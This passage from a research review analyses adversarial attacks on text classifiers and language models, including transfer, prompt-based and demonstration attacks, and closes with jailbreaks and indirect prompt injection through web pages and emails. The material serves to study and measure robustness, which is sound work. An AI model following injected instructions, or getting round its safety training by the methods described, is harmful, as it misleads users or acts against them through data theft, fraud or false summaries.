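4. It repeats these steps over ten rounds and keeps the result of each.

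The attack can change more words than its limit allows, then undo the least useful changes. In a 100-word review, this means changing about 20 words and restoring about five. The extra changes help because the effect of deleting a word doesn't reliably predict the effect of replacing it.

The four sets of weights produce about 40 candidates. To rank them, SEP-Attack swaps one more synonym into each candidate and measures how well the resulting variants still fool the surrogates. The reasoning is that a text that fools the surrogates in only one exact wording probably exploits a quirk of theirs. SEP-Attack then sends the ten best candidates to the victim model.

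That last ranking contributes very little. Without it, success against BERT fell from 58.8% to 58.4% on AG News and from 93.0% to 92.7% on Yelp. (The paper's comparison gives 99.1% for the full method on Yelp, but this appears to be the IMDB figure.) The number of variants is 2% of the text's length, rounded up, so a text of 50 words or fewer has only one variant. Over-editing matters much more. When Liu and colleagues stopped it at 17.5% of the words instead of 20%, success on AG News fell to 50.2%. Using diverse weights instead of random ones raised success by 1.5 percentage points on AG News and 3.3 on Yelp.

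These are the success rates against BERT:

| Dataset | SEP-Attack, ten candidates | Best other attack, 100 queries | Best earlier transfer attack, ten candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 70.2% | 63.1% | 38.0% |
| AG News | 58.8% | 40.5% | 22.4% |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 45.9% | 42.7% |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 45.4% | 37.4% |

SEP-Attack's advantage over the query-based attacks is largest on long reviews, partly because those attacks need more than 100 queries to do well there. With several hundred queries, TextFooler and the Bayesian attack of Lee and colleagues each succeeded on more than 99% of IMDB reviews. SEP-Attack does that searching on the attacker's own computer.

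The attack counts as a success if any of the ten candidates fools the victim. If each had an independent 20% chance, at least one would work 89% of the time. Real candidates resemble one another, so the gain is smaller, but success rates counted this way still overstate the chance that a single message would get through.

The 15% limit is also loose. It allows about 32 changed words in an average IMDB review, whereas the Bayesian attack changed about 13. In one IMDB example, an "engaging" story became an "implicate" story, and "good" performances became "adequate" ones, which is weaker praise.

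Liu and colleagues also tested two commercial sentiment services on 100 Yelp reviews, and three language models that they prompted to choose labels:

| Victim | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | not tested | 75.3% |
| Alibaba Cloud | not tested | 64.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% |

On Google Cloud, the best attack with 100 queries succeeded 37.1% of the time, about half as often as SEP-Attack. On Alibaba Cloud, the best such attack succeeded 59.8% of the time. That is about four points from SEP-Attack's rate, a difference that could easily be chance with only 100 reviews. The three language models were harder to fool than BERT, but they all date from 2024 or earlier. SEP-Attack also fooled BERT classifiers with added defences, though less often.

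### Surrogates built from a few queries or none

SEP-Attack needs surrogates that already perform the victim's task, so the attacker usually needs labelled training data. An attacker without such data can use the victim to label texts. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes the basic method, in which the attacker sends the victim artificial inputs, trains a surrogate on the victim's answers, and attacks the surrogate.

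*Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents CEMA, an attack on systems that perform several tasks on the same text, such as classifying, translating and summarising it. CEMA needs as few as 100 queries to train its surrogate, which is only a text classifier and is not trained to reproduce the victim's outputs. It attacks the surrogate with several existing methods, keeps the text that works best, and relies on that text disrupting the other tasks as well. Wang and colleagues tested CEMA on systems with two, three and six tasks, and on Google Translate, GPT-4o and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

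Success is harder to define for translation than for classification, because if an attack changes "cats" to "felines", the correct translation may change too. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* measures damage with BLEU, a score based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. A single altered text per original lowered the score for English-to-French translation by 23% on Google Translate and 41% on Alibaba's translator. Some of that drop may come from accurate translations of the new words.

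The victim-data attack, VDBA, prepares its texts without sending any queries. It needs only unlabelled texts of the kind the victim classifies. In *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) converted these texts to vectors, grouped them into two clusters, and trained a surrogate to tell the clusters apart. They then split each cluster in two and trained another surrogate on each split, repeating this for three rounds.

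The attacker hopes that moving a text from one broad cluster to another also changes its more specific label. Wang and colleagues compare this to altering a picture of a corgi until a model no longer classifies it as a dog, and so should no longer classify it as a corgi either. But the clusters may not match the victim model's categories. For example, a program might cluster film reviews by genre instead of by whether the reviewer liked the film.

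VDBA runs five attack methods on every surrogate. It keeps candidates that lower the surrogate's confidence by at least 0.35 and have a similarity of at least 0.85, then picks one by a weighted sum of the two measures. On SST5, a dataset of film reviews graded on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, it succeeded 52.1% of the time against DistilBERT and 45.0% against RoBERTa. The best competing attack, with up to 35 queries per text, reached 46.1% and 41.5%. Against GPT-4o, VDBA succeeded on 35.4% of SST5 texts.

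The attack worked almost as well with only five training texts, succeeding 45.3% of the time against DistilBERT on SST5. A surrogate cannot learn much about sentiment from five reviews, so the attack probably succeeds largely because small changes in wording can easily shift a five-grade label.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they again used altered SST5 reviews, this time to attack RoBERTa models trained on other data. A model with 28 emotion labels changed its answer 85.7% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the model with five grades and 33.8% for one with three sentiment labels. A slight rewording might be enough to move a text from one emotion to a neighbouring one. The success rate was only 19.4% against a model trained on a very different task, sorting questions by type.

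### Victims whose labels vary

Most attacks are designed for a victim model that returns one label from a fixed list. Some classifiers return several labels, so a happy message might get "joy", "surprise" and "love". A prompted classifier may also return a label outside the list, such as "happy" when the list contains only "joy".

*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* presents TDOA, which replaces these changing labels with broad groups. The attacker asks the victim to label 50 texts, converts each text and its labels to vectors, and sorts them into three clusters. A surrogate trained on the clusters has a fixed set of answers. "Joy", "love" and "happy" would ideally fall into the same cluster.

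TDOA pushes each text towards the cluster farthest from it in meaning. It ranks words by how much deleting them raises the surrogate's confidence in that cluster, then replaces words with synonyms that raise that confidence. It stops when the surrogate's label changes or the similarity score falls to 0.94. Aiming for the farthest cluster raised the average success rate against language models from 37.1% to 45.5%.

 

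When a victim model returns several labels, the paper measures success by the share of the original labels that disappear. If "joy", "surprise" and "love" become "joy" alone, the score is 2/3. Added labels do not count, so adding "anger" to "joy" scores zero. For language models, any change of label counts as a success, which would include a harmless change from "joy" to "happy".

The results show how much extra candidates help:

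| Victim | Dataset | One candidate | Five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Emotion | 40.8% | 63.7% |
| | SST5 | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Emotion | 50.3% | 75.2% |
| | SST5 | 50.8% | 80.7% |

These query counts leave out the 50 queries used to label the training texts. Those extra queries are negligible when attacking thousands of texts, but not when attacking only one.

### Victims that change

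TDOA fooled GPT-4.1 more often than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4.1 is newer. An attacker who stores adversarial texts for later use needs to know whether they will still work after the model is updated.

*Effectiveness of Static Text Adversarial Methods on Continuously Updating Models* (2026) reports that attacks become significantly less effective against classifiers that keep training on new data, based on tests with two victim models and three datasets. Image attacks have the same problem. In *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed altered images to carry general features of the wrong category rather than those specific to one model version. Their method beat the alternatives by an average of 31.28% after updates that increased the number of categories ninefold.

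Updates to general language models have less predictable effects. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Over Time*, tried existing adversarial texts, including some from the AdvGLUE collection, on successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen. In one test they altered the instruction that asked GPT-3.5 to classify SST-2 sentences. The last column gives the drop as a share of the original accuracy:

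| GPT-3.5 version | Accuracy, normal instruction | Accuracy, altered instruction | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 87.4% | 55.6% | 36% |
| November 2023 | 18.9% | 3.8% | 80% |
| January 2024 | 74.2% | 43.0% | 42% |

The November version scored 18.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Its low scores partly reflect trouble following instructions, since it often failed to answer in the required format. GPT-4's lower accuracy under attack on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, also partly reflects a decline at the task itself. Between the first and last versions, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 65.2% with altered instructions and almost as much, from 87.1% to 68.5%, with normal instructions.

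The altered texts in this study were prepared on other models, so they did not depend on the quirks of a particular GPT version, which may explain why updates did not reliably stop them. More recent models show similar reversals under other kinds of attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the attack success rate fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on the next point release.

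Users may not know when an update happens. Liu, Cong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 every week in early 2024 under its general model name. On February 16, OpenAI switched that name from the June version to the January version. Accuracy fell that week on three of the five datasets, both with and without adversarial changes, and rose on another.

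## Attacks on language models that classify by prompt

A prompted classifier receives an instruction, often a few worked examples (texts with their correct labels), and the text it has to label. The model reads all of this as one stretch of text, so a change to any part can change the label it assigns.

Different people control different parts of the prompt. Someone posting a review can change only the review. The developer writes the instruction and usually chooses the examples, which may come from material that outsiders supplied. An altered review affects one label, but an altered instruction or example stays in the prompt and can affect every text the model labels afterwards.

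### Fixed sets of altered texts

The easiest way to test a prompted classifier is to reuse existing adversarial examples. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known collection, AdvGLUE, which draws on five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. One is SST-2, the film review sentences. In QQP, the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. In MNLI and RTE, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question.

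Wang and colleagues combined 14 methods. Five alter words, including TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack and the swarm attack with HowNet. Five rearrange sentences or add something irrelevant, and four are collections that people wrote by hand or from templates. In one example, a meaningless web link after a question about the Dutch Republic made the models wrongly accept the next sentence as an answer.

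The automatic attacks searched for texts that one of three surrogate models (BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models) would misclassify. Wang and colleagues kept a text only if the other two also misclassified it, and discarded word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. Five people then labelled the texts. Only about 10% of the generated texts got the original label from at least four of them. ELECTRA, a fine-tuned model, averaged 93.2 on ordinary GLUE but 41.7 on the final test set of 4,978 texts.

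AdvGLUE++ is a 2023 successor to AdvGLUE, made with character-level and word-level attacks on three open chat models, Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. Its texts were not filtered as AdvGLUE's were. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) used it to measure how much less accurate compressed language models were on the altered texts than on the originals.

Testing a new model on these texts is a transfer attack, since they were prepared against other models. A good score may mean that the new model is robust, or only that its weak points differ from those of BERT or Vicuna. The model may also have been trained on some of the published texts. An attacker who prepares texts against the new model could do better, and PromptAttack is a way to try this with few resources.

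### PromptAttack

Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, had the victim model write the adversarial examples. For a positive film review, their prompt has three parts:

1. It gives the review and states that its label is positive.
2. It asks for a new version that has the same meaning but that should get the label "negative".
3. It gives one editing instruction and asks for the new sentence and nothing else.

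The attacker then gives the new sentence to the same model as an ordinary classification task. The attack does not require gradients, confidence scores or a surrogate model. If a task involves two sentences, the attack changes only one of them.

The table shows how often each of the nine possible editing instructions worked against GPT-3.5, averaged over the GLUE tasks. For the last column, the prompt also included five sentences, each shown before and after the same kind of edit.

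| Editing instruction | Success | Success with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Put typos in up to two words | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Change up to two letters | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| Add up to two characters at the end | 8.9% | 10.4% |
| Replace up to two words with synonyms | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Delete up to two words that add no meaning | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| Add up to two neutral words | 9.7% | 13.4% |
| Add a meaningless username at the end | 13.7% | 15.2% |
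| Paraphrase the sentence | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| Change the syntax | 11.8% | 17.0% |

Some successful edits are tiny. A sarcastic review offered the reader "a real deal on leftover enron stock". GPT-3.5 labelled it negative, but adding ":)" to the end changed the label to positive.

A filter removes versions that differ too much from the original. For character and word edits, it rejects a text if more than 15% of the words have changed. All versions must also reach a minimum BERTScore, which compares the vectors of individual words. Let p be the average similarity between each word of the original and its closest match in the new version, and let q be the same average starting from the new version. Then

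BERTScore = 2pq / (p + q)

The minimum for each task was the average for AdvGLUE's texts, between 0.92 and 0.94. If a version fails the filter, PromptAttack returns the original text and the attempt counts as a failure.

The full attack tries all nine instructions. If several versions fool the model, it keeps the one with the highest BERTScore. These are the average success rates:

| Victim | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | PromptAttack | PromptAttack with examples |
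|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.58% | 9.77% | 50.82% | 40.08% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.76% | 10.36% | 63.20% | 61.80% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.51% | 6.64% | 42.54% | 48.34% |

The examples helped against GPT-3.5 but not against Llama 2. The 7B model often copied the examples' layout, printing the original sentence, an arrow and the new sentence, and the filter rejected the result.

PromptAttack's success rate was 48.34%, compared with 25.51% for AdvGLUE, but PromptAttack had nine attempts at each text. Without examples, no single instruction succeeded more than 15% of the time, so one PromptAttack rewrite was less effective than a ready-made AdvGLUE text. Applying only the filter's limit on changed words cut AdvGLUE++'s success rate from 39.23% to 6.64%. Without any filter, PromptAttack reached about 60%. Xu and colleagues reasonably dismiss the unfiltered results as meaningless, since some AdvGLUE++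 texts are gibberish. One changed "Doctors Without Borders is an international aid organization" to "doctors without margin is an external tending governance".

The nine instructions often fooled GPT-3.5 on the same texts. If their successes had been independent, their combined success rate without examples would have been about 60%, not 42.54%. Some texts were probably so close to the boundary between two labels that many different edits could change the model's label.

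### Would harmless rewrites work as well?

The title *An LLM Can Fool Itself* suggests that the victim model can identify its own weaknesses and choose edits that exploit them, but the attack's success could have simpler explanations. The model might label the same text differently on a second reading, or it might make mistakes after almost any rewording, even one not meant as an attack. Nine attempts would give both effects more chances to change the label.

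Language models often choose words partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. Suppose a model labels some texts correctly at first but has a 5% chance of mislabelling each one on every later reading. After nine more readings, it would have mislabelled 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, of the texts at least once, without any attack. The figure is much lower if the uncertainty is concentrated in a few texts. If one text in ten has a 50% chance of being mislabelled and the rest are always labelled correctly, the average error rate for one reading is still 5%, but nine readings produce errors on only about 10% of the texts.

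Xu and colleagues say they left GPT-3.5's settings at their defaults, although they give a temperature of zero for their printed examples. Their results suggest that random variation was not the main cause of PromptAttack's success, at least on SST-2. The synonym instruction changed only 1.4% of labels on that dataset. If GPT-3.5 often changed its answer at random, it should also have done so on the synonym rewrites, unless the filter rejected most of them. Nine independent attempts, each with a 1.4% chance of changing the label, would succeed at least once about 12% of the time, far below the 56% that PromptAttack achieved on SST-2 without examples.

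Harmless rewording is harder to rule out. One of the more successful instructions tells the model to add a random username, which a simple program could do. PromptAttack also gives the model no feedback, so it can't learn from failed rewrites. If the model were exploiting its own weaknesses, its rewrites should work best against itself, but GPT-3.5's rewrites fooled Llama 2 7B 64.9% of the time and Llama 2 13B 73.8%, compared with 48.3% for GPT-3.5 itself. Rewrites by Llama 2 7B fooled GPT-3.5 38.2% of the time, only four points less than GPT-3.5's own rewrites made without examples.

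A proper control would have two parts. The first would submit each unchanged text nine more times. The second would use the same nine editing instructions without the request for a wrong label, apply the same filter, and count a text if any of the nine versions changed its label. The difference between the two controls would measure the effect of ordinary rewording, and the difference between the second control and PromptAttack would measure what the request for a wrong label adds. People would also need to check the labels in both sets of edited texts, because a model asked for a wrong label may change what the sentence says.

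Xu and colleagues do not report a control for rerunning the clean text or for paraphrasing it. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a later benchmark for a different group of models, includes both as baselines and excludes them from its count of successful attacks. That is the right design, but its results do not show how GPT-3.5 would have responded to nine harmless rewrites in 2023.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran an earlier experiment with a comparable control in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*. They studied classifiers that are partly prompted and partly fine-tuned. The developer puts a template such as "It was a ___ movie" before each review and trains RoBERTa to fill the blank with a word that stands for the label. Because this task resembles RoBERTa's original training, 16 examples per label can be enough.

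The attack searches for universal triggers using the original RoBERTa, before any developer has trained it to classify. The triggers are the phrases that most disrupt RoBERTa's predictions of hidden words in ordinary Wikipedia text. One was "Videos Loading Replay", which probably worked because RoBERTa's training data included web pages full of stray button labels. The phrase caused one classifier to accept a fake news story as real and another to label a hateful tweet as harmless.

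With three attempts allowed per text, the best set of triggers succeeded 49.9% of the time on average over six datasets. Phrases of five random words, also allowed three attempts, succeeded 17.7% of the time on average, ranging from 5.6% to 33.0% depending on the dataset. Random words could therefore achieve about a third of the attack's success rate, and over half of it on SST-2. The remaining 32 percentage points are good evidence that the search found triggers more effective than random phrases. The triggers also succeeded about 41% of the time on classifiers built from BERT, but conventionally fine-tuned classifiers were not vulnerable to them.

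Repeating each test would also help. In research on jailbreaks, *The Great Pretender* (2026) warns that an attack with a 70% success rate in one paper might get 50% or 85% in a replication because of chance and inconsistent judging. It proposes counting a prompt as successful only if it succeeds in all of several independent evaluations. Applied to a classifier, this rule would count an altered text only if it gets the wrong label every time and the original gets the right label every time.

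### Altered instructions

Changing the instruction can cause errors even when the input text is unaltered. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) generated 4,788 altered instructions for 13 datasets in *PromptRobust*, a benchmark first released as PromptBench. Most of the datasets were for classification, but some were for translation and mathematics. They said they aimed to imitate the mistakes and odd phrasing of ordinary users, not to model a real attacker.

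Researchers adapted seven existing methods to change the instruction but not the texts being classified. DeepWordBug, for example, changed "Determine" to "Qetermine". Others replaced words, or added random strings or phrases like "and true is true". The last method wrote instructions in six other languages and translated them into English, to imitate the phrasing of people from different countries.

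The search looked for changes that increased the error over a whole dataset, which took about 100 passes through the data for each altered instruction. Zhu and colleagues therefore used samples of the larger datasets. They measured the damage as a share of the original performance:

performance drop = 1 − (score with altered instruction) / (score with original instruction)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the drop is 33%. These are the averages for six models over all the attacks:

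| Model | Average drop | Drop on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 8% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 24% |
| Flan-T5-large | 13% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 18% | 17% |
| Llama 2 13B | 51% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 69% | 83% |

Larger models were not always more robust. Flan-T5-large, with 0.8 billion parameters, lost much less accuracy than Vicuna, with 13 billion. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 and UL2 may be robust because both were trained extensively on tasks with written instructions.

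GPT-4's result is not comparable with the others because Zhu and colleagues tested it with altered instructions they had prepared on ChatGPT. Searching for new ones on GPT-4 would have cost too much. Altered instructions generally transferred poorly between models. For example, BERT-Attack's changes prepared on ChatGPT lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by only 5%. GPT-4 might therefore have done worse against instructions prepared on GPT-4. The paper describes GPT-4 as more robust than ChatGPT on all tasks, but its table shows GPT-4 losing more performance than ChatGPT on SST-2 and on a reading comprehension test.

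Word replacement caused the largest average drops, 33% for BERT-Attack and 31% for TextFooler. The character attacks caused drops of 21% and 17%, and the added phrases and strings caused drops of 11% and 12%. The translated instructions caused a drop of 22%, about the same as the stronger character attack, even though they were closer to ordinary rewording.

Some of these drops would probably have occurred without an attack. Zhu and colleagues wrote ten instructions of each type and attacked only the three that performed best. Because these three were unusually good, even an ordinary rewording of one would often be worse than the original. To separate this effect from the attacks, they could have compared the altered instructions with the seven they had set aside. In their human study, at least 85% of the participants considered the altered instructions acceptable, but an acceptable instruction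 can still explain the task less clearly than the original.

One proposed explanation for the errors is that altered words draw the model's attention away from the text being classified. In one case, the model gave more weight to "Qetermine" than to "awful" in the review. However, the analysis covers only texts that the model got wrong after the change, so it can't measure how often the same shift occurs without an error.

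Prompts with three worked examples lost 21% on average, while prompts with no examples lost 33% or 34%. Examples show the model what to do even if the instruction is garbled. Examples did not help every model in the PromptAttack experiments, where the attack changed the text being classified instead of the instruction. On one version of MNLI, adding examples to the prompt lowered PromptAttack's success rate against GPT-3.5 from 49% to 40%, but raised it from 51% to 94% against Llama 2 7B. Xu, Kong and colleagues guess that the examples confused the smaller model.

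### Altered worked examples

*Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces advICL, an attack that alters the examples in a prompt but leaves the instruction and the text to be classified unchanged. It searches the examples much as TextFooler searches a text, but it can insert, delete or swap characters as well as replace whole words. The examples' labels stay the same, and each altered example must have a similarity of at least 0.8 to its original.

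These are the success rates for two models on SST-2 and on DBpedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into categories:

| Model | Dataset | One example | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | SST-2 | 41.9% | 44.0% | 56.4% |
| | DBpedia | 59.4% | 91.3% | 97.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | SST-2 | 28.1% | 45.3% | 67.1% |
| | DBpedia | 48.2% | 88.2% | 96.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that more examples make a model less robust, but extra examples also give the attacker more words to change. They could have separated the two explanations by adding examples while letting the attack change only one. Their finding therefore does not contradict that of Zhu and colleagues, whose examples were all clean.

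Some of the highest success rates were against weak classifiers. On RTE with eight examples, advICL had a 100% success rate against LLaMA 7B, but the model classified only 61.8% of the texts correctly before the attack, not far above chance for two labels.

The basic version of advICL requires each text in advance and prepares new examples for it. A second version searches for examples that cause errors on many texts. It goes through a small set of texts in random order, alters the examples to make the model misclassify each one, and keeps a change only if it also lowers accuracy on the whole set. The resulting examples succeeded on up to 72.3% of new DBpedia texts. This version is more practical for an attacker who can insert material into a shared prompt but cannot see what the model will classify later.

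In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) tried to make the model output one particular label. This is a white-box attack, because the attacker is the model's publisher. The attack adds a short suffix to each example in the prompt and uses the model's gradients to choose words that make "positive" more likely, whatever review follows.

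With eight examples, the attack lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on negative SST-2 sentences from 81.0% to 0.0% and raised its accuracy on positive ones to 100%, because the model labelled every sentence positive. With two examples, accuracy on the negative sentences fell only to 73.4%. A developer would probably notice a classifier that always returned the same label, but might miss a less drastic change.

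Zhou and colleagues also tried character changes like those advICL uses, but these failed to push Llama 3.1 towards "positive". Its accuracy on negative sentences with eight examples was 85.8%, slightly higher than with clean examples. Simple typos in the examples may therefore threaten newer models less, although an attacker with access to gradients could still control Llama 3.1 completely.

As a defence, Zhou and colleagues put a few clean examples into the prompt alongside the altered ones. For OPT-6.7B, an older model, placing the clean examples before the altered ones raised accuracy on negative SST-2 sentences from 2.0% to 56.0%. An attacker who expected the clean examples could take them into account when choosing the suffixes.

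### Language models as writers

The model that writes an adversarial text need not be the model under attack. Xu, Kong and colleagues also tried their PromptAttack texts on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that they had fine-tuned for each task. The figures again count a success if any of the nine versions worked:

| Victim | Written by GPT-3.5, all tasks | Written by GPT-3.5, SST-2 | Written by Llama 2 7B, all tasks |
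|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.3% | 75.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 64.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |
| BERT | 36.9% | 78.4% | 28.5% |
| RoBERTa | 34.3% | 74.9% | 25.3% |

(The paper also gives results for Llama 2 7B's texts against Llama 2 13B, but these are identical to the results for texts that the 13B model wrote itself, so one set is probably a copying error.)

The fine-tuned classifiers were harder to fool on average, as they were in most of the tests by Liang and colleagues. The SST-2 results are suspicious, though, because four different models changed their labels on at least three quarters of the reviews. The four models may share a weakness that the texts exploit, but many of the reviews may also have become more positive or more negative.

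Some of the printed examples support the second explanation. GPT-3.5 rewrote a review calling *Chelsea Walls* "a triple-espresso endurance challenge" so that it described the challenge as "exhilarating", which gives a model some reason to label the review positive. PromptAttack makes this problem more likely by asking for a sentence with the same meaning and a different label. With examples in the prompt, the success rate of the syntax instruction rose from 17.6% to 48.9% on SST-2 but fell slightly on QQP. Adding a flattering adjective to a film review is easier than changing whether two questions are the same.

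Madrueño, Fernández-Isabel and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing text adversarial example generation using large language models*, gave the attacking language model more guidance. Their method first asks the model to paraphrase the text. It then uses the victim's confidence scores to find the words that most affect the label, as older attacks do, and asks the model to replace those words with synonyms, misspell them or insert neutral words beside them.

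Madrueño and colleagues tested this on sentiment classifiers for single sentences and full reviews. They report that it fooled the classifiers 29% to 85% more than the best existing methods they examined, while preserving the meaning about as well. Scores for meaning preservation need particular care with paraphrases, because a paraphrase can change the tone of a whole sentence without using any obviously wrong word.

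### Tests on newer models

The models attacked in these experiments have changed more slowly than the models people use. PromptAttack's main results are for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and Liu and colleagues still included GPT-3.5 when they tested SEP-Attack in 2026.

*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) includes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 among its victim models. It tests its own transfer attack and several earlier methods that query the victim. CE Attack prompts the model to output a confidence level, which gives the attacker a score even if the service returns only text. Emoji Attack adds sequences of emoji without changing the words, and LimeAttack replaces words with synonyms.

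| Attack | Queries per text | GPT-4o, Emotion | GPT-4.1, Emotion | GPT-4o, SST5 | GPT-4.1, SST5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE Attack | 12–17 | 58.0% | 60.3% | 55.6% | 66.8% |
| Emoji Attack | 9–10 | 49.9% | 46.0% | 49.6% | 45.3% |
| LimeAttack | 25–26 | 23.1% | 24.9% | 31.1% | 30.5% |

These attacks still changed many labels two years after PromptAttack, and GPT-4.1 was no more robust than GPT-4o overall. But the results are only roughly comparable with those for GPT-3.5, because Emotion's six labels and SST5's five grades are easier to shift between than the two labels of SST-2. Emoji can also express emotions, so a new label may sometimes be correct. The paper reports no results for classifying the unchanged text repeatedly, so some of the changes may be random.

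*DecisionRobust* shows how much checking the labels can matter. It tested six "decision models" on 10,093 altered versions of 1,332 samples. It generated the altered versions by attacking one of the models, Jev, and gave the same ones to the other five. The "raw" columns count a success if any altered version of a sample changed the answer. The "checked" columns count a success only if that version also passed checks on its label. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

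| Model | SST-2, raw | SST-2, checked | MMLU, raw | MMLU, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 93.9% | 73.5% | 99.0% | 64.1% |
| KEV | 70.2% | 34.0% | 95.6% | 50.0% |
| AutoTrust | 75.5% | 24.5% | 92.6% | 25.5% |
| OpenJEV | 64.6% | 16.7% | 91.2% | 23.5% |
| Bosun | 68.1% | 31.9% | 71.9% | 62.5% |
| Liquid D1 | 77.6% | 38.8% | 96.9% | 42.7% |

On SST-2, the checks removed at least half of the apparently successful attacks against every model except Jev, and about three quarters of those against OpenJEV. The checks also changed the models' ranking. Bosun looked the most robust on MMLU before the checks but had the second-highest attack success rate after them, behind Jev. The SST-2 sample had only 50 texts, so small differences between models mean little, but the effect of the checks is too large to be due to chance.

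Even after the checks, the altered texts transferred to the other models on 17% to 39% of SST-2 samples. Some models from 2026 therefore have a weakness similar to the one PromptAttack exposed in GPT-3.5, though success rates measured without the checks exaggerate it. Measurement has improved most clearly since 2023, with label checks and clean reruns now in the same benchmark.

There is less evidence about reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. These steps might help a model recover from a typo or an irrelevant username, but they also give it more chances to go wrong. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) compares models that write out their steps with "latent" ones, which keep them as internal vectors. Its white-box and black-box attacks alter the input without changing the task. Applying PromptAttack to a reasoning model,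 with the controls it lacked, would test more directly whether the extra steps make a prompted classifier harder to fool.

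## Attacks that change what a language model writes or does

A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but a request to a language model usually has many acceptable answers. A chatbot asked for help with a crime can refuse or comply in many ways, or produce something in between, so an attacker who wants it to comply has no label to flip.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the attack success rate for a forbidden behaviour y as

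ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is one of N prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's reply, and c is a judge that returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The formula contains no original text and no similarity score, so the result depends heavily on how c decides what counts as the behaviour.

The formula also omits the condition that the model handled the request correctly before the attack. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the harmful requests without any attack, so the baseline compliance rate for attacks on those requests is 8.0%.

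### Who attacks and whom it harms

Jailbreaks and prompt injections can use similar wording, but they differ in who writes it and who suffers:

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | the user | usually a third party |
| Where the text enters | the user's own message | a web page, email, document or other material the model reads |
| Aim | content the model was trained to refuse | an answer or action the user did not ask for |
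| Who is harmed | mostly the public | mostly the user |

Many papers call the injections in this table "indirect". They use "direct prompt injection" for a user's message that overrides the application developer's instructions, which is closer to a jailbreak.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. An attacker can publish the injected text where a search tool will find it, email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or trick a user into pasting it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the page open in a browser, text on that page could control it, even text the user could not see. Greshake and colleagues list data theft, fraud and false summaries among the possible harms, and describe a worm in which an email assistant reads an injection and sends it on to other people.

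The damage an attack can cause depends on what the model can do. A chatbot without tools can only mislead its user. If the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools such as email or online banking, an attacker can also make it send messages or money.

### Why the attacks work

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, propose two explanations for jailbreaks. One is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. A prompt can combine a harmful request with a harmless-looking instruction that the model cannot follow if it refuses. In one experiment, GPT-4 complied with some of these prompts. When Wei and colleagues reversed the harmless-looking instructions, it produced no forbidden content for any prompt in the set, so its earlier compliance depended on the conflict and not just on the extra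 text.

The other explanation is that safety training covers fewer cases than general training. A model may learn from the internet how to read an unusual encoding but never see a harmful request in that encoding during safety training. It then understands such a request but has not learned to refuse it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends this idea by proposing that a model may resist several techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them.

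Attacks based on the two explanations succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on all 32 prompts that Wei and colleagues had taken or adapted from the developers' safety tests. Both models are long out of date, but the researchers' argument about larger models is less dated. More general ability does not remove a conflict between goals, and it can widen the gap between what a model understands and what its safety training covers.

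*A Systematic Survey on Black-Box Attacks in Large Language Models* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into those that manipulate the context, those that transform the text and those that a program generates. The first two groups roughly match the two explanations, while the third is defined by how the attacker finds the prompt.

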